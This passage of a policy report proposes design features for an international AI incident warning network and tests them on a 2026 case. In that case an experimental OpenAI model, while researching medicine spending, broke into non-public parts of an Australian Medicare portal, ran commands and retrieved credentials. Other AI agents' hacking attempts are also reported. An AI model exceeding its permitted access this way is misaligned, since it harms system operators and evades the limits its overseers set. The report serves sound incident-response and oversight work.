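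They also disagree about how many countries to trust. Suppose each recipient of a secret has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, independently of the others. With 22 recipients, the chance of a leak is about 20 per cent. If one UN member told the other 192, it would be about 85 per cent. This is a good reason to keep the details of an unrepaired flaw within a small group, but a weak reason to keep a precaution secret, such as advice to disconnect an agent from the internet. A leak of that advice does little harm, and every country that hears it can use it.

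Supporters of wider membership reply that a small group chooses whom to protect. The signatories of the September declaration want countries in all regions to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, and China objects to exclusive groups for its own reasons. But a universal channel could also disappoint these supporters if the US and China considered it unsafe, because the two countries would then share only harmless information through it and save the important warnings for their allies.

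The last disagreement is about legal force. Wong wants to try voluntary sharing before considering anything wider, while the September declaration envisages an institution that could verify what states and companies do. A voluntary scheme can start sooner and will attract governments that would never sign a treaty, but its members can withhold warnings when others most need them. In 1986, the Soviet Union already had access to voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents, but it said nothing about Chernobyl until Sweden asked.

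A binding duty would not have solved that problem by itself. China had a duty to answer WHO in January 2020, but its answer was late and incomplete. A legal duty to report AI incidents would be stronger if outsiders could also discover incidents. Singapore's pilot could help by collecting reports from users, even if the US and China never joined it.

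## Design features for an AI warning network, tested on one incident

Other industries have already tried most of the arrangements that an AI warning network could use. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared incident reporting in nine American ones: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, they describe a reporting system by seven dimensions. Four of them change a lot when the report goes to a foreign regulator:

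| Dimension | Options | What changes when the recipient is foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or holding somebody accountable | Little |
| Senders and recipients | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees, governments | The sender is often a government that did not see the incident itself |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Little, though countries disagree more about rights |
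| Stage of the danger | Hazard, exposed hazard, near miss or harm | Little |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Nobody can easily fine a government that stays silent |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | The sender must decide whether to name the company as well as the person who reported |
| Action afterwards | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | The sender can't control what the recipient does |

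Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine won't volunteer their mistakes. Regulators usually run the compulsory systems. Agencies that can't punish anyone, such as NASA in aviation, are better placed to run voluntary ones. A regulator may also prefer not to receive reports that make its own work look bad.

They also recommend collecting reports from several kinds of people. One study they cite estimated that the US Federal Aviation Administration learned of 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed.

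Wei and Heim looked for common and good practice but did not measure which systems prevented the most harm. The systems they studied were also domestic, so the international precedents are a better guide to the four dimensions that change.

### Who sends and who receives

An AI warning network should follow up unofficial reports, as WHO does for disease outbreaks. If it accepted warnings only from governments, the messages would be few and official, but members would hear only what each government chose to pass on. Developers, companies that use AI and independent researchers could write to any country's contact point, which would check a report before forwarding it. If contact points had too few staff to check reports, a hoaxer could cause alarm in 20 countries. The network would then do better to start with a short list of outsiders whose earlier reports had been reliable.

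Each country's contact point should be reachable at any hour, like the national focal points for disease outbreaks. A government could set up a new AI office for this, or use its AI institute or cyber agency. The cyber agency is usually the quickest choice because it already has night staff and secure links. But it would be the wrong choice for warnings about chatbots that worsen mental illness, unless it could pass them to a named official in the health ministry. Any of these offices would be too slow if it needed a minister's approval for every message.

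Messages can travel directly between contact points or through a central office. After a nuclear accident, the state involved notifies both the IAEA and the countries at risk. Direct messages are faster and let the sender decide who sees sensitive information, but a central office can notice that six countries have each had a small problem with the same AI agent. An AI network should probably copy the nuclear arrangement, with the sender writing to the countries at risk and copying in the central office. This would backfire if a member distrusted the office enough to stop sending anything sensitive. The US and China may well distrust any central office that much, in which case a direct link between them would be better than nothing.

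### What to put in the first message

A sender could wait for a full investigation, or it could send a first warning within 24 hours and the details later, as the EU's NIS2 directive requires. An AI network could set the same deadline, counted from when officials judge that another country may be at risk, and have senders label the first message as provisional.

Warning quickly does harm if recipients take drastic steps over a report that turns out to be wrong. For example, a hospital that disconnects a diagnostic system may delay treatment. A provisional warning should therefore recommend precautions that are easy to carry out and reverse where possible, such as keeping logs, changing passwords or restricting what an AI agent can access. If the only useful precaution is disruptive, it may be worth taking another day to check the facts, unless lives are at immediate risk.

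Existing forms range from the four items in a Californian report to the 87 in the financial sector's FIRE format. About ten fields are enough for a duty officer to decide what to do. Most can be free text, but the product, version and supplier should have standard names. A form this short would be a poor basis for research, so the network should collect the remaining details afterwards.

Besides a Traffic Light Protocol label, the message needs a limit on how recipients may use it, like the limits in IOSCO's memoranda. The sender could allow any use, protective use only, or protective use plus enforcement with the sender's consent. Protective use only is a sensible default, because a developer will reveal less if its report can be used as evidence in 20 countries.

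But this default would be unfair to a country if an AI agent had broken into its computers. Its police shouldn't lose the right to investigate because a foreign government warned them first. The use limit should apply only to the message, so that the country can still use its own logs and seek other evidence through the courts.

### What happens after the message arrives

A warning network could ask nothing of recipients, ask them to acknowledge a warning, or ask them to report what they did about it. The European Systemic Risk Board asks for a report under its "act or explain" rule. An AI network could require members to acknowledge a warning within 24 hours, pass it to the organisations at risk within another 24, and report back within two weeks. In a small country that receives several alerts a week, officials might spend more time writing reports than protecting those organisations. The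 network could then require reports only for the most serious warnings.

The sender should correct its message as the facts change, and withdraw it when the danger has passed. If it writes only when it has news, the recipient can't tell whether silence means that nothing has changed or that somebody forgot. Updates on fixed dates avoid this, and signatories of the EU's Code of Practice already accept such dates for their updates to the AI Office. A warning could also lapse after a month unless the sender renewed it, so that emergency restrictions didn't stay in place by accident. But automatic lapse would be dangerous for a model that people had downloaded, because their copies would still work after the warning expired.

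Exercises can reveal problems before an emergency does. The simplest is a test message like those the UN sends to its cyber contacts. A better test is to give officials an invented incident and measure how long the warning takes to reach a power company. Unannounced exercises at awkward hours give the most realistic results, but somebody may mistake one for a real attack, so every message should be clearly labelled as an exercise. The network should postpone an exercise if members are busy with a real incident.

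Finally, the network could publish how often it was wrong, which the IMF and the FSB don't do for their secret Early Warning Exercise. If the network published only its false alarms, officials could improve the figures by sending fewer warnings, so it should also estimate how many risks it missed.

One way to estimate how many incidents the network misses is to compare its warnings with incidents that outsiders discover independently. Suppose the network warns about 60 incidents in a year, outsiders find 40, and 24 appear on both lists. The network caught 24 of the outsiders' 40, or 60 per cent. If it caught the same share of all incidents, its 60 warnings imply a total of about 100, so it missed about 40. The true number of missed incidents is higher if the network and outsiders tend to notice the same conspicuous cases.

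Publication would be a mistake if the network sent so few warnings that readers could work out which company each one concerned. In that case, the network could publish combined totals for several years.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was experimental and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. It had trouble finding the figures and got into non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later said the model had run commands, written files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). The company said the model had not accessed individual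 patients' records.

Some details remain in dispute. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) points out that the service was meant for the public and accepted requests without a login. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, suggested that the files the model wrote might have been charts the portal made automatically, but its analysis came before OpenAI's fuller account and does not explain the commands or the credentials. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had released the model's activity logs by early October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

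The sequence of warnings is clearer. On 23 November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which are the basis for the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). With some dates from Bot Mutiny, it runs as follows in Australian time:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, during a review that followed the Hugging Face incident |
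| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
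| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes the breach public |

OpenAI notified Australia by email just under 83 days after the breach. News reports usually say 84 days because they count from the American date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email.

It is not clear from public accounts whether OpenAI told any US authority before it told Australia. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September and later said Altman had not mentioned the breach. The exact date of that meeting is also unclear.

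OpenAI's models had also reached other Australian sites, and the company contacted their operators separately. It told the Victorian health department on 10 September, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. OpenAI said the last case fell below its threshold for disclosure because the data appeared to be public. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI did not say what its thresholds were.

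OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said OpenAI had learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

About 92 days passed between the breach and the day the national cyber coordinator heard of it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it, and the Australian government then took 9 days to pass the news to the coordinator. A warning network could do little to shorten the time OpenAI took to find the breach.

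### The same case with a warning network

Suppose that the network had existed in August, that the US had a contact point, and that American law had required OpenAI to report within 72 hours. Suppose also that OpenAI found the breach on 12 August, though it may have done so earlier. If everyone had just met the deadlines suggested above, the dates would have been:

| Step | What happened | With the network |
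|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the breach | By 12 August, exact date unknown | 12 August |
| OpenAI tells a US authority | Unknown | 15 August |
| The US warns Australia | Unknown | 16 August |
| Staff at Services Australia read the warning | 11 September | 18 August |
| They confirm the flaw | 15 September | 22 August, if this again takes four days |
| Other countries at risk hear of the method | Unknown | 16 August |
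| Services Australia repairs the flaw | Unknown | Unknown |
| Australia reports back to the US | Unknown | 30 August |

Services Australia would have read the warning 24 days earlier. The step on 16 August is the most doubtful, because an American official would have had to decide that the breach was worth reporting abroad. Under the eight-question trigger, the official could have called it a loss of control and escalated it, or decided that a breach of a site full of aggregate statistics could never cause severe harm and discarded it. A simpler rule would avoid this argument by requiring officials to tell another country whenever an AI system gets into its computers without permission.

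The US contact point could have sent the following message, which is invented but uses the facts in OpenAI's email of 10 September:

| Field | Message |
|---|---|
| 1. Sender and status | US contact point, duty officer. First message, provisional |
| 2. What happened | An AI model made the server behind the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service carry out instructions sent through its public interface, without a password |
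| 3. When | 19 June, Australian time. Not known whether anyone else has used the flaw |
| 4. AI system | Internal OpenAI model, not released to customers |
| 5. Effects so far | The model read parts of program files and settings, listed files and wrote a small test file. No evidence yet that it took personal information or credentials |
| 6. Confidence | High that the breach happened, low about its full extent |
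| 7. Who else may be at risk | Operators of similar reporting software. Countries not yet known |
| 8. Precautions | Restrict public access until engineers have checked the server. Keep all logs since 1 June. Change any passwords and keys stored there |
| 9. Sharing and use | TLP:AMBER. For protection and repair; please ask before any other use |
| 10. Next update | Within 72 hours, even if there is nothing new |

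Field 5 would have been wrong, because OpenAI said on 28 September that the model had retrieved credentials. But an agency that followed the advice in field 8 would already have changed them. A good precaution can therefore protect the recipient from an error elsewhere in the message. The mistake also shows why the sender should write "no evidence yet" and follow up, rather than wait for certainty.

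Even without a new reporting law, a national contact point would have helped. OpenAI could have sent it one message about all the affected Australian sites, and the national cyber coordinator could have known on 10 September instead of nine days later. An exercise might also have revealed the weakness of the public inbox. A daily check at a fixed time finds any message within 24 hours, but OpenAI's email was not found for more than 35 hours.

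The network would not have prevented the breach in June. Its main benefit would have been to give other intruders less time to use the same flaw, though there is no public evidence that any did. Other countries might have gained more. Bot Mutiny reports that the research lab Transluce found AI agents had made crude attempts to hack an American education website and Canada's national archive, although officials in both countries saw no sign of a successful attack. Transluce also linked attempts against the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare in May and June to OpenAI. It is not clear when Transluce first saw this activity, but if it had noticed at the time and could have written to Australia's contact point, officials might have been on their guard before the Medicare breach.

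By early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents. A central office with a list of those incidents could have shown each government which of its agencies and companies were affected.

### Dangerous details, company secrets and open models

A warning can teach somebody how to do harm, and Wei and Heim note that information about security flaws is riskier to share than information about safety hazards. But different recipients need different amounts of detail. Services Australia needed to know how the model got in so it could confirm and repair the flaw, while Canada needed only the general method and a precaution.

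OpenAI has published anonymised summaries of what its agents did. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) lists the categories of activity, including the use of exposed credentials and "command injection" (tricking a server into running an intruder's instructions). A security team can check its own systems for these weaknesses without learning which other sites had them.

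Even a warning that states only a precaution can help attackers, since advice to switch off one feature of a product shows them where to look. Most recipients may also be unable to do anything useful about some dangers. If a released model could help a novice make a biological weapon, a warning to every hospital would mostly draw attention to the model. In such cases, the sender should tell only the developer and the governments that can restrict access or prepare a medical response.

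Companies may also worry about trade secrets and lawsuits. Trade secrets are the easier problem, because a first warning rarely has to include them. The sample message, for example, contains nothing about how OpenAI built or trained its model.

Liability is harder. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it. After reporting it, the company faced a parliamentary inquiry, a government taskforce and calls for legal action. Another developer might conclude that it is safer to say nothing. Much of the criticism was about the delay, though, so a prompt report would probably have done OpenAI less harm.

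Governments could promise not to use the report itself as evidence against the company, while remaining free to investigate the breach. They could also send reports to an office that doesn't impose fines, which fits what Wei and Heim found in other industries. Complete immunity would go too far, because a developer could escape responsibility for serious negligence by filing a report. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting of AI incidents. This is mildly encouraging, but neither had much to gain by opposing it before that committee.

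Open models are the hardest case because their developers usually can't see what downloaded copies do. Services Australia had not noticed the Medicare portal breach on its own, and if somebody had used a downloaded copy of an open model to get in, no company would have had records to review.

Pesticides pose a similar problem, since their makers can't watch every field. American authorities therefore gather information from farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and hospitals, among others. For open models, the equivalent sources are victims of attacks, companies that rent out computing power, websites that distribute models, and independent researchers. Their reports would be less complete than a developer's and often wouldn't identify the model responsible. The network could still describe the traces an attack left, so that other countries could search their own logs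 for them. Any precautions would have to protect the model's possible targets.
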